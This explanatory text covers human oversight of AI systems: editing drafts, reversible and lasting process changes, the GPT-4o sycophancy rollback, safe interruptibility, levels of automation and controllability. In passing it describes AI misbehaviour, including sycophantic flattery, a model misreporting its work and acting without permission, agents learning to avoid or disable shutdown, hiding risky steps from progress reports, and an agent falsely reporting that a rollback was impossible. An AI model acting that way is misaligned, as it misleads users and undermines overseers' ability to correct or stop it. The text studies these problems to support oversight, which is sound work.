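A draft saves nothing if the overseer reads it, finds it useless and starts again. Let *w* be the time it takes to write a reply unaided, *r* the time to read and judge a draft, *e* the time to edit a usable one, and *u* the share of drafts that are usable. Drafts save time on average only if

*r* < *u* × (*w* − *e*).

If writing from scratch takes 180 seconds, editing a draft 60 and reading it 40, each usable draft saves 120 seconds of writing. More than a third of the drafts must then be usable for the time saved to exceed the time spent reading them all. In the live trials, staff used a fifth or fewer, so the drafts may well have saved no time. Doctors can limit the lost time by learning to ignore the drafts.

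Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing drafts would need. They trained a language model to compare drafts with replies that clinicians had written, counting what a clinician would have to delete from and add to each draft to produce the reply. With the best commercial model they tested, a fifth of the draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 43 percent of what the clinician wanted to say. They concluded that the best drafts would reduce clinicians' edits by 25 to 26 percent. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another reduced edits by 24 percent, so differences between clinicians account for much of the remaining work.

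Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the university's account of this research, says that editing may take longer than writing. That is possible, but the estimate doesn't show it, because it counts changes to the text, not minutes. The estimate also assumes that clinicians edit the draft into the reply they would have written alone. In practice, they may edit less because they accept a different reply that is just as good, or because the draft anchors them and they accept a worse one.

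Checking can take most of the effort even when the draft needs few changes. A radiologist has to examine the images with or without a draft, so a draft can safely save only the time spent writing. If it saves more, either the radiologist has looked less carefully or the draft has helped them look more efficiently, and timing alone can't show which. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that drafts halved the time they took to interpret a CT scan and write the report, from 26 to 13 minutes. They also said they had reviewed each scan carefully first. The researchers left accuracy to a separate evaluation.

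Time savings also vary from person to person. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* timed three radiologists. With AI drafts, one cut their average writing time from 72 to 52 seconds. Another went from 143 to 127 seconds and the third from 134 to 147, but those two differences could be due to chance.

For some tasks, checking properly means doing the work again, as it did for the experts who tried to check every graded answer for Faas and colleagues. An organisation that needs that level of assurance has little reason to expect a draft to save time.

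### Designs that help

An organisation can limit how far people can change an output. If nobody can move a forecast by more than 2 percentiles, no edit can make it more than 2 percentiles worse. The experiments with students' test scores favour such limits, but in the sales forecasts the small adjustments were the harmful ones. The results probably differ because of what people knew. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may reduce accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. A company whose planners have such information could instead discourage small adjustments, for instance by requiring a reason for each, and be especially strict about upward ones.

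A radiologist can reduce anchoring by noting their own findings before seeing the draft. This keeps their reading independent, but the draft can no longer save them time examining the scan.

Software can also mark the passages most likely to be wrong, so the editor checks those first. This works only if the marks match real errors. A mistake the AI system made with high confidence would go unmarked and might look safer than it is, and a fracture missing from the draft has no passage to mark. For omissions, a reminder may work better. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest prompting clinicians with themes instead of drafted content where clinicians differ most. For example, a prompt to consider asking about symptoms lets doctors decide what to write and gives them no wording to anchor on.

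With an agent, the most useful thing to edit is often the plan. If the agent that paid the 40 invoices had first listed the payments, the bookkeeper could have deleted them from the list before any money left the bank. A plan is usually much shorter than the work it describes, so it takes less time to check, and one correction can prevent many wrong actions. The plan has to be specific, because an overseer can't tell what to correct in "Delete unused files" unless the plan names the files. The program that carries out the agent's requests should also block any action outside the edited plan, because the model may not follow it.

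## Changing how the system works

Editing an agent's plan corrects only the current task. If a bookkeeper deletes duplicate payments from the list an agent proposes this month, the agent may well propose similar ones next month. To prevent that, somebody has to change the process, for instance the agent's instructions or the records it works from.

### Temporary and lasting changes

A temporary process change applies to one case or one period, and then the system goes back to its usual settings. A passenger might ask a self-driving car to slow down on a scenic road, or a warehouse manager might give an ordering system extra data about an emergency. A lasting change stays in force until somebody reverses it. Examples include new instructions, filters that block certain outputs, retraining, and a return to an earlier version of the model.

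Herrmann calls a lasting change a "reconfiguration" and uses an office coffee machine to explain how it differs from a temporary one. A knob adds extra water to a single cup. If the machine kept that setting, the next person would get weak coffee without knowing why. People who share a system need to find it in its usual state, so Herrmann wants temporary changes to expire automatically, like the timed interruption of the truck's brake assistant. A well-designed machine would also let the user choose whether an adjustment applies to one cup or all later ones.

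Only the change to the system expires. If the warehouse manager's emergency data leads to a larger order, the extra goods will still arrive.

### Herrmann's six levels

Herrmann sorts temporary interventions into six levels. He gives examples for systems that control something continuously, such as a car or a heating system, and for systems that decide one case at a time, such as warehouse software.

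| Level | What the person does | Continuous control | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system or rejects its output, then lets it resume | Halting automatic parking until children have passed | Delaying one order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over, or modifies the output | Driving by hand past a construction site | Entering the special requirements of an emergency |
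| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Lowering the speed in a scenic landscape | Entering a rule that certain goods no longer have priority |
| 4 | Changes settings to find out what happens | Raising an alarm threshold to see whether it prevents a needless alarm | Avoiding a route to see whether deliveries get faster at rush hour |
| 5 | Changes settings for a future period or type of case | Reducing garden watering for several days | Delaying certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
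| 6 | Changes several connected processes or cases | Postponing several household appliances until the sun is out | Holding an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

The levels run from the least mental effort to the most, and Herrmann measures effort mainly by how much planning an intervention needs. At level 1, the person only has to decide when the system should resume. At level 3, they have to anticipate what a new setting will do. At level 4, they are unsure what it will do, so they have to watch the results and adjust. At level 5, the results take longer to appear, and at level 6, a change to one process can disturb another.

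Herrmann derived this order from a psychological theory of how people plan and check their actions, and did not test it in experiments. The order is plausible on average, but there must be exceptions. For example, steering through a construction site at level 2 is probably more tiring than lowering the speed at level 3. The boundaries between levels are also loose, since Herrmann counts the spoken command "slow down" as level 2.

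One problem can call for several levels of intervention. Suppose a factory's maintenance system detects fluctuating pressure in a pump and warns that the pump is about to fail. The operator can reject the warning (level 1) and keep a spare pump ready in case the system was right. They can also raise the amount of fluctuation needed to trigger a warning (level 3). At level 4, they look up past failures that the system correctly predicted and check whether it would still have predicted them with the higher threshold. This check is especially useful before a lasting change, because it shows which correct warnings the factory would lose.

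### Moving a fraud threshold

Changing a threshold changes the decision in every case that scores between the old threshold and the new one, whereas an override changes only one. Suppose a bank's system scores each card payment from 0 to 100 and blocks those that score 80 or more. On a typical day it scores 100,000 payments, of which 500 are fraudulent.

| Score | Genuine payments | Fraudulent payments |
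|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 100 | 250 |
| 80 to 89 | 300 | 100 |
| 70 to 79 | 900 | 60 |
| Below 70 | 98,200 | 90 |

The system therefore blocks 350 frauds and 400 genuine payments, and lets 150 frauds through. A customer complains that the bank has blocked a plane ticket purchase that scored 84. A clerk checks with the customer and overrides the block, which releases that one payment.

A manager who wants to prevent such complaints could raise the threshold to 90. Each day, the bank would then block 300 fewer genuine payments but let through 100 more frauds. Lowering the threshold to 70 instead would stop 60 more frauds a day but block 900 more genuine payments.

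Whether the bank should change the threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If a missed fraud costs the bank €100 and a wrongly blocked payment costs €10, raising the threshold saves €3,000 a day and loses €10,000. Lowering it saves €6,000 and loses €9,000. The bank should therefore leave the threshold at 80, even though the customer was right about the ticket. With these scores, raising the threshold is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs less than 3 times as much as a wrong block, and lowering it is worthwhile only if a missed fraud costs more than 15 times as much.

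A narrower rule may do better. The bank could let through ticket payments to an airline the customer has used before, even when they score between 80 and 89. If this rule releases 40 genuine payments and 2 frauds a day, it saves €400 and loses €200.

The people who ask for a change often see only one kind of error. Customer service hears from people whose payments the bank has blocked, and the fraud team hears from victims of fraud the bank didn't block. To count both kinds of error, the bank has to ask customers about blocked payments and wait for fraud reports on the payments it allowed.

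### When repeated corrections justify a lasting change

Herrmann treats frequent, similar interventions as a reason to reconfigure the system. If a car occasionally parks too close to a tree's unprotected roots, the driver can correct it each time. But if the space is near the driver's home and the car uses it every day, a permanent adjustment makes more sense. In a more serious example, a system wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship of benefit fraud. Correcting these cases one by one would help only the people whose cases somebody reviews.

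Depending on the system, users may make a small adjustment themselves or ask technical specialists to make it. The system may also detect a pattern and suggest a change, but in Herrmann's account people make the final decision.

A pattern becomes visible only if someone records the interventions. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores one at a time while the tool kept miscalculating. If they had logged a reason for each override, the county might have noticed how often the tool counted zeros where the records showed a history. Studying many cases together like this belongs to what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer.

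People who repeatedly override a system may be repeating a mistake. Most of the bail judges did worse than the court's algorithm, so adjusting it to agree with them would have built their errors into it. Repeated overrides are therefore a reason to investigate before changing the system.

Investigators also have to find the right cause. Herrmann distinguishes faults in the sensors, the interpretation of their data, the decision and its execution. If a car parks badly because its camera is dirty, a new parking rule will not fix the problem and may make the car park worse once the camera is clean.

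### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and had to reverse the update within days. The company described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced this to the model's training. The company rates the model's responses using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial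 alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and no pre-launch evaluation specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The reversal took place in stages:

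- OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday.
- Staff monitored usage and user feedback for the next two days. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they had expected.
- Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each conversation.
- On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

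According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the rollback reached free users overnight and was due to reach paying users later on Tuesday. The faulty version was therefore in full use for about three days before the rollback began and for up to another day during the rollback.

OpenAI introduced the new instructions quickly and says they reduced much of the harm, but they left the retrained model in place. The rollback replaced the model but also removed any improvements in the update. Correcting the training so the next update would not have the same fault was a longer job. None of these measures could undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

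Individual users could not have fixed the fault, because OpenAI controlled the model, its training and the system prompt. A user could write custom instructions asking for franker answers, but these affected only that person's conversations, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many users also had little reason to suspect a fault, since OpenAI had not announced the update in advance. A person who receives a flattering answer can't easily tell whether everyone else is getting one too. Users helped by complaining, but their thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the problem.

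After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. When a company cancels a model before release, it doesn't have to move users back to an older version.

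### Three faults in Claude Code

Rolling back a change is much harder when nobody knows which change caused the problem. In spring 2026, users complained that the coding agent Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
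| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated the deletion at every turn | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. The engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

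The instruction to write shorter messages had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction in its next release. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to introduce changes gradually when they might make the model less capable.

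Unlike the ChatGPT users, Claude Code users could reverse one of the changes themselves, with a command that restored the higher reasoning setting. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the lower default. Some may have done so deliberately, since less reasoning also meant faster answers. Still, this suggests that a provider's choice of default can matter more than whether users can change it.

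### A habit that spread through training

A change in training can affect outputs it was not meant to change. OpenAI describes a harmless example in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often in their metaphors.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that OpenAI had trained its models to adopt on request. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward signal for this style tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin".

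OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same rate in responses without that personality. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit can carry over to other situations, and the company then reinforced this one by using some of the model's answers as training material.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which developed the same habit. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins and published a command that let users remove it. As with GPT-4o, the instruction was a quick fix that left the cause in the model, and it was easier to reverse than retraining.

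### Learning from interruptions

In both cases, a model learned something unintended from OpenAI's reward signals. A system that learns while people supervise it can also learn things they didn't intend when they interrupt it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that bring the most reward. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outside work is more important. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Leaving aside the time spent going outside, the outside job now brings an average of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside even when the weather is dry.

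The person meant to protect the robot from rain but accidentally taught it to avoid its main job. A more capable robot might learn to disable the off switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple simulated tests for learning agents, includes one where the agent can disable its interruption by stepping on a button.

People can stop nearly any agent, so Orseau and Armstrong ask what an agent learns from being stopped. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually acts as if nobody would interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

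Their first step is to keep interruptions out of the task that the agent is learning. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action, rather than appearing as an event in the world, like rain. The learning algorithm then processes a shutdown as if the agent had chosen it. Whether this prevents the agent from learning the wrong lesson depends on how the algorithm updates its estimates.

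### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning methods. Each keeps a table that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After an action, the method adds the reward just received to an estimate of what will come next, and moves the entry in the table towards that total. With *r* for the reward, *s′* for the new situation, *a′* for an action there and *γ* for a factor that gives later rewards less weight, the totals are:

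- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the highest value of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for any action *a′*
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for the action *a′* that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, which brings no reward in itself. Its table gives "carry a box" a value of 1 and "shut down" a value of 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *γ* be almost 1 and let each job end after one box.

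If it rains and a person shuts the robot down, Q-learning still uses the value of the best available action, so it records that going outside is worth about 1. Sarsa uses the forced shutdown and records 0. After many wet and dry days, Sarsa's estimate settles at about 0.5. This is below the 0.6 that sorting is worth, so the Sarsa robot stays inside while the Q-learning robot keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa with a small modification. After an interruption, the modified version updates its table using an action the robot would have chosen itself, instead of the one the person imposed. In the example, that action is normally to carry a box, so the estimate returns to about 1.

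Q-learning is "off-policy", which means it can learn the best way to behave while the agent is behaving differently. Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns the value of what the agent actually does, including what people make it do. Q-learning would not have helped if the robot had experienced the shutdown as part of its environment, because it too would have learned that going outside often brings no reward.

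### What the proof assumes

The result for Q-learning and modified Sarsa holds only in the limit of endless learning, so it does not establish how the agent will behave after a week. It also requires people to have given the agent the right reward function, so it cannot help with a fault like the one in GPT-4o.

The proof requires that the number of situations is finite and that the agent can get from any situation to any other. The second condition rules out mistakes that the agent can't recover from, even though these are a common reason for interrupting it. The rewards must have upper and lower limits, and the agent's adjustments must shrink over time at a suitable rate. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often.

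To meet this last condition, Orseau and Armstrong let the agent ignore some stop commands at random, and make this steadily rarer. If people always interrupted the agent at the same spot, it would never find out what lies beyond. Under one of their schedules, the agent could still ignore up to about 7 percent of commands after a million steps. Under another, which counts visits to each situation separately, it could ignore at most 1 percent after 10,000 visits to a situation. Even 1 percent would be too much for an emergency stop on a machine that can injure someone.

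They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one could build this agent, because its calculations are impossible to carry out in full, but they offer it as a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. If the warehouse switches its robot off at two every morning, the robot should put down its box beforehand. To do that, it has to take the interruption into account, but a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if it won't be interrupted.

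### How far the result applies to language models

The proof does not cover today's language models, which cannot try every response in every possible conversation. The training that OpenAI describes also keeps no table of values. It makes highly rated responses more likely, much as policy-gradient methods do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists both policy gradient and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods of this kind have an easy fix.

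Most interruptions, such as pressing "stop", also don't change a language model at the time, because the provider usually keeps the model fixed while people use it. An interruption can affect the model later if the provider trains it on records of interrupted tasks.

The provider then has to decide how to score the interrupted tasks. If it counts each one as a failure, training will discourage whatever led to the interruption. This is useful if the agent was about to delete a live database. But the same scoring would reward an agent for avoiding interruption by finishing before anyone reacts, or by leaving the risky step out of its progress reports. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the records of interrupted tasks also introduces bias. If people mostly interrupt tasks that are going wrong, the remaining records will make a risky approach look safer than it is.

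A language model may also resist shutdown even if it has never been interrupted. It has learned from human writing, and it can infer from its instructions that it will not finish the task if it is stopped. Safe interruptibility concerns only what an agent learns from being interrupted, so a model that met the definition could still use this reasoning to avoid shutdown.

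## The control each option requires

Only someone who holds a model can retrain it, and most people who oversee AI systems have far less control than that. Gaube and colleagues list the overseer's "level of control" among the things that shape an intervention, along with the nature of the task and the features of the intervention. The main text of their framework has no scale for measuring this control, but it includes two questions about any planned intervention.

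Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight capability from feasibility. Oversight capability is whether the overseer is able to act. It covers authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility is whether the intervention is available and workable in the situation. It depends, for example, on how often somebody would have to intervene, how much effort and money it would take, and how urgent the problem is.

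### Access, authority, knowledge and time

Apart from costs, the two questions mostly come down to four things that an overseer may have or lack:

- Access is a working route to whatever has to change, such as a stop button, a settings page or the model's files.
- Authority is permission to use that route for this purpose.
- Knowledge is an understanding of what the system is doing, together with the skill to choose and carry out the right action.
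- Time is the interval between the moment when the overseer can notice a problem and the moment when acting no longer helps.

People often have access to an AI system without the authority to intervene in it, or authority without access, although Gaube and colleagues treat access as part of authority. The researcher who posed as the agent Ash's owner could shut Ash down but had no right to. A hospital's clinical lead may have the right to change an X-ray tool's threshold but be unable to because the manufacturer provides no setting for it.

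Gaube and colleagues describe three preconditions for monitoring: the information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly. Knowledge can fail at any of these points. Nobody at Knight Capital acted on the emails about the error, while the operators at DuPont's chemical plant noticed their alarms but misread them.

Having more of one requirement rarely makes up for lacking another. A manager with full authority and a free week still can't recall faulty reports if the hospital kept no record of them. The main exception is that people can use extra time to gain knowledge, as the engineers did when they needed more than a week to confirm the bug in Claude Code.

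Willingness is separate from control, since a radiologist who leaves a doubtful finding alone for fear of blame has control but doesn't use it. Coordination matters when the four parts are split among several people. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they wrote down each person's role and found that two official overseers might each leave oversight to the other.

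### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have long used a related scale, which rates how much of a decision a machine takes over. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the two had proposed levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

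Most people now cite a condensed version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces its ten levels. The first two columns below paraphrase them, and the third shows what each level leaves to the person.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Make and carry out the whole decision |
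| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choose any of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow or disregard the advice |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Approve or withhold approval |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | Veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learn of the action afterwards |
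| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Learn of it by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and determines itself whether to inform the person | Learn of it only if the computer reports it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. At level 5, no money leaves the bank until the bookkeeper approves the payment. At level 6, the money leaves at five o'clock unless the bookkeeper cancels the payment, and at level 7 the bookkeeper gets a notice after the money has gone. From level 7 upwards nobody can prevent the payment, so the bookkeeper can only ask for the money back or change the agent's instructions for next time. Both require the bookkeeper to know about the payment, which is less certain at levels 8 and 9. Levels 5 and 6 fall on either side of the line Baum and Laux draw between being in the loop and being on the loop.

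Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital's CT tool may receive scans, search them for bleeding and reorder the queue on its own, while the radiologist makes the diagnosis. Separating the stages shows more clearly where a person can intervene. The radiologist can disregard the tool's analysis when making the diagnosis, but needs a separate control to restore the order of the queue.

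### Five levels for AI agents

A newer scale starts from the role of the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. Their five levels leave the user different controls:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent acts only on request or after approval.
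2. As a collaborator, the user can edit the agent's plan, change its contributions and take over its work at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over or to edit its output freely.
4. As an approver, the user can specify in advance which actions need approval. After that, the agent involves them only to approve such actions or when it can't continue alone.
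5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

On this scale, users may lose the ability to edit freely halfway up, but they can still stop the agent at the top level. Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. An agent with the same model and tools could work at any of the five levels, so a developer could restore an option by changing the interface.

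A high level of autonomy doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator. A level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the only difference between them is one careless approval. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to sort agents by risk and requires more rigorous governance at the higher ones. That seems reasonable as long as the classification also depends on which tools the agent can use.

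### Criticisms of the levels

Johnson and colleagues point out that the original 1978 table covered only "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems, in which people and machines make many decisions at once. The level of autonomy they assign then depends on how they define the task. A car that can follow an empty road but can't deal with traffic is fully autonomous if that is the whole task, but only partly autonomous if the task is to cross a city. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation.

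They also doubt that the levels run from less to more. A computer that offers a few options has largely settled the matter if it filters out the best one and the person has no other way to learn of it, even though the choice seems to be the person's. Stopping also receives little attention. At level 6 in the original table, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the human's listed functions don't include a stop.

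Manheim and Homewood attribute many of the problems to what the levels leave out. The levels focus on deciding and acting, but the failures that critics describe, such as a person losing track of the situation, mostly arise earlier, when the person has to make sense of it. Of the four parts of control, the levels describe access fairly well and knowledge poorly. For example, a bookkeeper who has an hour to veto a payment is at level 6 whether or not they can tell that the payment is a duplicate.

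There is also little evidence that levels of automation predict how well people perform complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments and found that only four had used participants other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. In routine operation, performance on the main task improved with more automation in one of these five experiments, worsened in another, and showed no relationship to it in the other three. They accept that the levels may predict performance on simple laboratory tasks.

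Some practitioners have given up on the levels. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in different combinations, which don't fall into a single order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said they had.

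The levels also have defenders, including David Kaber, the researcher Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to. He wants to refine the levels because they are handy and designers have nothing better. Sheridan answers in his own book that the 1978 report was never meant to guide design, and he has also remarked that people took the levels more seriously than expected. The levels still have a modest use for overseers, who can apply them to one decision at a time to see whether a design lets them approve or veto the decision, or only find out about it later.

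### Controllability and handover

Whether a person can intervene also depends on how the system was built. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification with the number TS 8200, defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. The controller may be an authorised person or another external agent, such as a separate piece of software. Two conditions must hold:

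- The system can represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

Agents have failed in both ways. Replit's agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, and Ash had no means of halting itself.

ISO/IEC uses the term "control point" for each place where a controller can act on the system. It may be a switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The control points that serve a particular purpose form a "span of control". An emergency stop may need only one control point, whereas undoing an agent's work may need one in every system the agent has changed.

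A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and can no longer receive or carry out workable instructions. The cause may be as ordinary as a broken connection. ISO/IEC also counts every uncertain state as unsafe. By that standard, a halted agent is still in an unsafe state if its overseer doesn't know whether it left scripts running.

ISO/IEC calls it a transfer of control when control passes from a system to a person, or from one person to another. The new controller takes over a set of control points, which can include confirming that they have done so, and the old controller releases them. The transfer itself does not change what the system does. For example, a driver who takes the wheel from an automatic steering system has completed the transfer before making the first turn.

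The order of the two parts matters. If the steering system releases the wheel before the driver has hold of it, nobody is steering for a moment. If the driver takes hold while the system is still active, the two may work against each other. A confirmation helps with the first danger because the system can keep steering until it receives one. But a confirmation doesn't show that the driver understands the traffic, and ISO/IEC warns of uncertainty on both sides during a transfer. Ideally, the transfer also stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity and interrupts both sides as little as possible.

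Handing control to a remote operator requires more. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists three requirements for remote control: a link to a qualified human operator, two-way communication, and information for monitoring the system. Even these may not be enough when many systems need help at once, as Waymo's taxis did during the San Francisco power cut.

ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight. Controllability provides access to the system and some of the knowledge needed to intervene. The organisation still has to appoint somebody with the authority to act and give them enough time to do so.

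### The five options compared

The table shows what each option typically requires.

| Option | Access | Authority | Knowledge | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A control that works without the system's cooperation | Over everyone who relies on the system | That something is wrong, and that halting is safe | Little to act, but often little available |
| Override | A decision point, or a control that accepts a different answer | Over one case | That the output is wrong, and for a replacement, what would be better | Enough to judge the output before it takes effect |
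| Edit | The output in a form that the person can change | Over one output | Which parts are wrong and what is missing | Enough to check the whole output before anyone uses it |
| Undo | Every affected system, with records or a saved copy | Over those systems, or the agreement of others | What the system did, and when | Often hours or days, before others act on the effects |
| Process change | The inputs, settings, instructions or model | Over all later cases | The cause, and the effect of the change on other cases | Enough to diagnose, test and introduce the change |

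Stopping an AI system can require a great deal of authority, so it is not always the option that needs the least control. On the scale for agents, the off-switch is the last control a user keeps, but this describes what the user has access to rather than how much authority stopping requires.

One option clearly requires less control than another only if it requires no more of any of the four parts and less of at least one. Rejecting a drafted report clearly requires less control than editing it. Both decisions affect a single report, but a radiologist only has to know that the draft is bad to reject it, and has to find and correct each error to edit it. This comparison doesn't cover replacing the draft with a new report, which requires the radiologist to know what the right report would be.

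Stopping and editing can't be ranked in this way, because stopping can take less knowledge than editing but more authority. To suspend the CT tool, a clinical lead needs to know only that its flags have become unreliable, not why or which patients have a bleed. But the suspension affects every radiologist and every patient, so the hospital will restrict who may order it. A radiologist who changes a bleed from the left side to the right in a draft report needs years of training, but permission to change only that report.

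Stopping a system sometimes requires knowledge too. Somebody who shuts down a chemical plant needs to know the correct sequence of steps, and somebody who stops a train has to warn the next one. Designers can reduce what the person must know by building the sequence into the equipment. An automatic shutdown follows steps that engineers had months to work out.

The authority needed to stop a system depends mainly on how many people rely on it. A person can halt their own agent without anyone's permission. A transit escalator is an exception, because anyone may press the stop button even though it affects every rider. The transit authority gives the public this permission in advance because someone could die while waiting for an employee.

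Process changes vary the most. A user can rewrite their standing instructions to a chatbot in a minute, while OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o.

### Who controls a copy of a model

A language model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Who can intervene, and how, depends on who has a copy of the weights and runs the model.

When a model's weights stay on the provider's servers, a customer who sends it requests over the internet can stop using it at once, reject or edit anything it produces, and halt their own program. They can also change their instructions and, if the provider offers it, pay for extra training on their own examples. They can't halt the model for anyone else, examine how it was trained, or keep an old version that the provider withdraws.

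This customer therefore has substantial control over their own use of the model but almost none over the model itself. The provider can intervene for every customer at once. This helps when a fault needs correcting, but it can disrupt a business that depends on a model the provider withdraws.

The provider's control isn't complete either. Manheim and Homewood describe customers who get around a provider's restrictions by modifying the prompt or using extra training to reverse the safety measures. They count this as circumventing a control, which they distinguish from never having had one. The provider can still respond, for example by closing the customer's account.

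A firm that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers controls all six places to halt an agent except the supply of chips and, usually, the electricity. It can interrupt the model's reasoning, keep a version unchanged for years, restore that version after a failed update, and retrain the model. No outside company can switch the model off or change its behaviour overnight.

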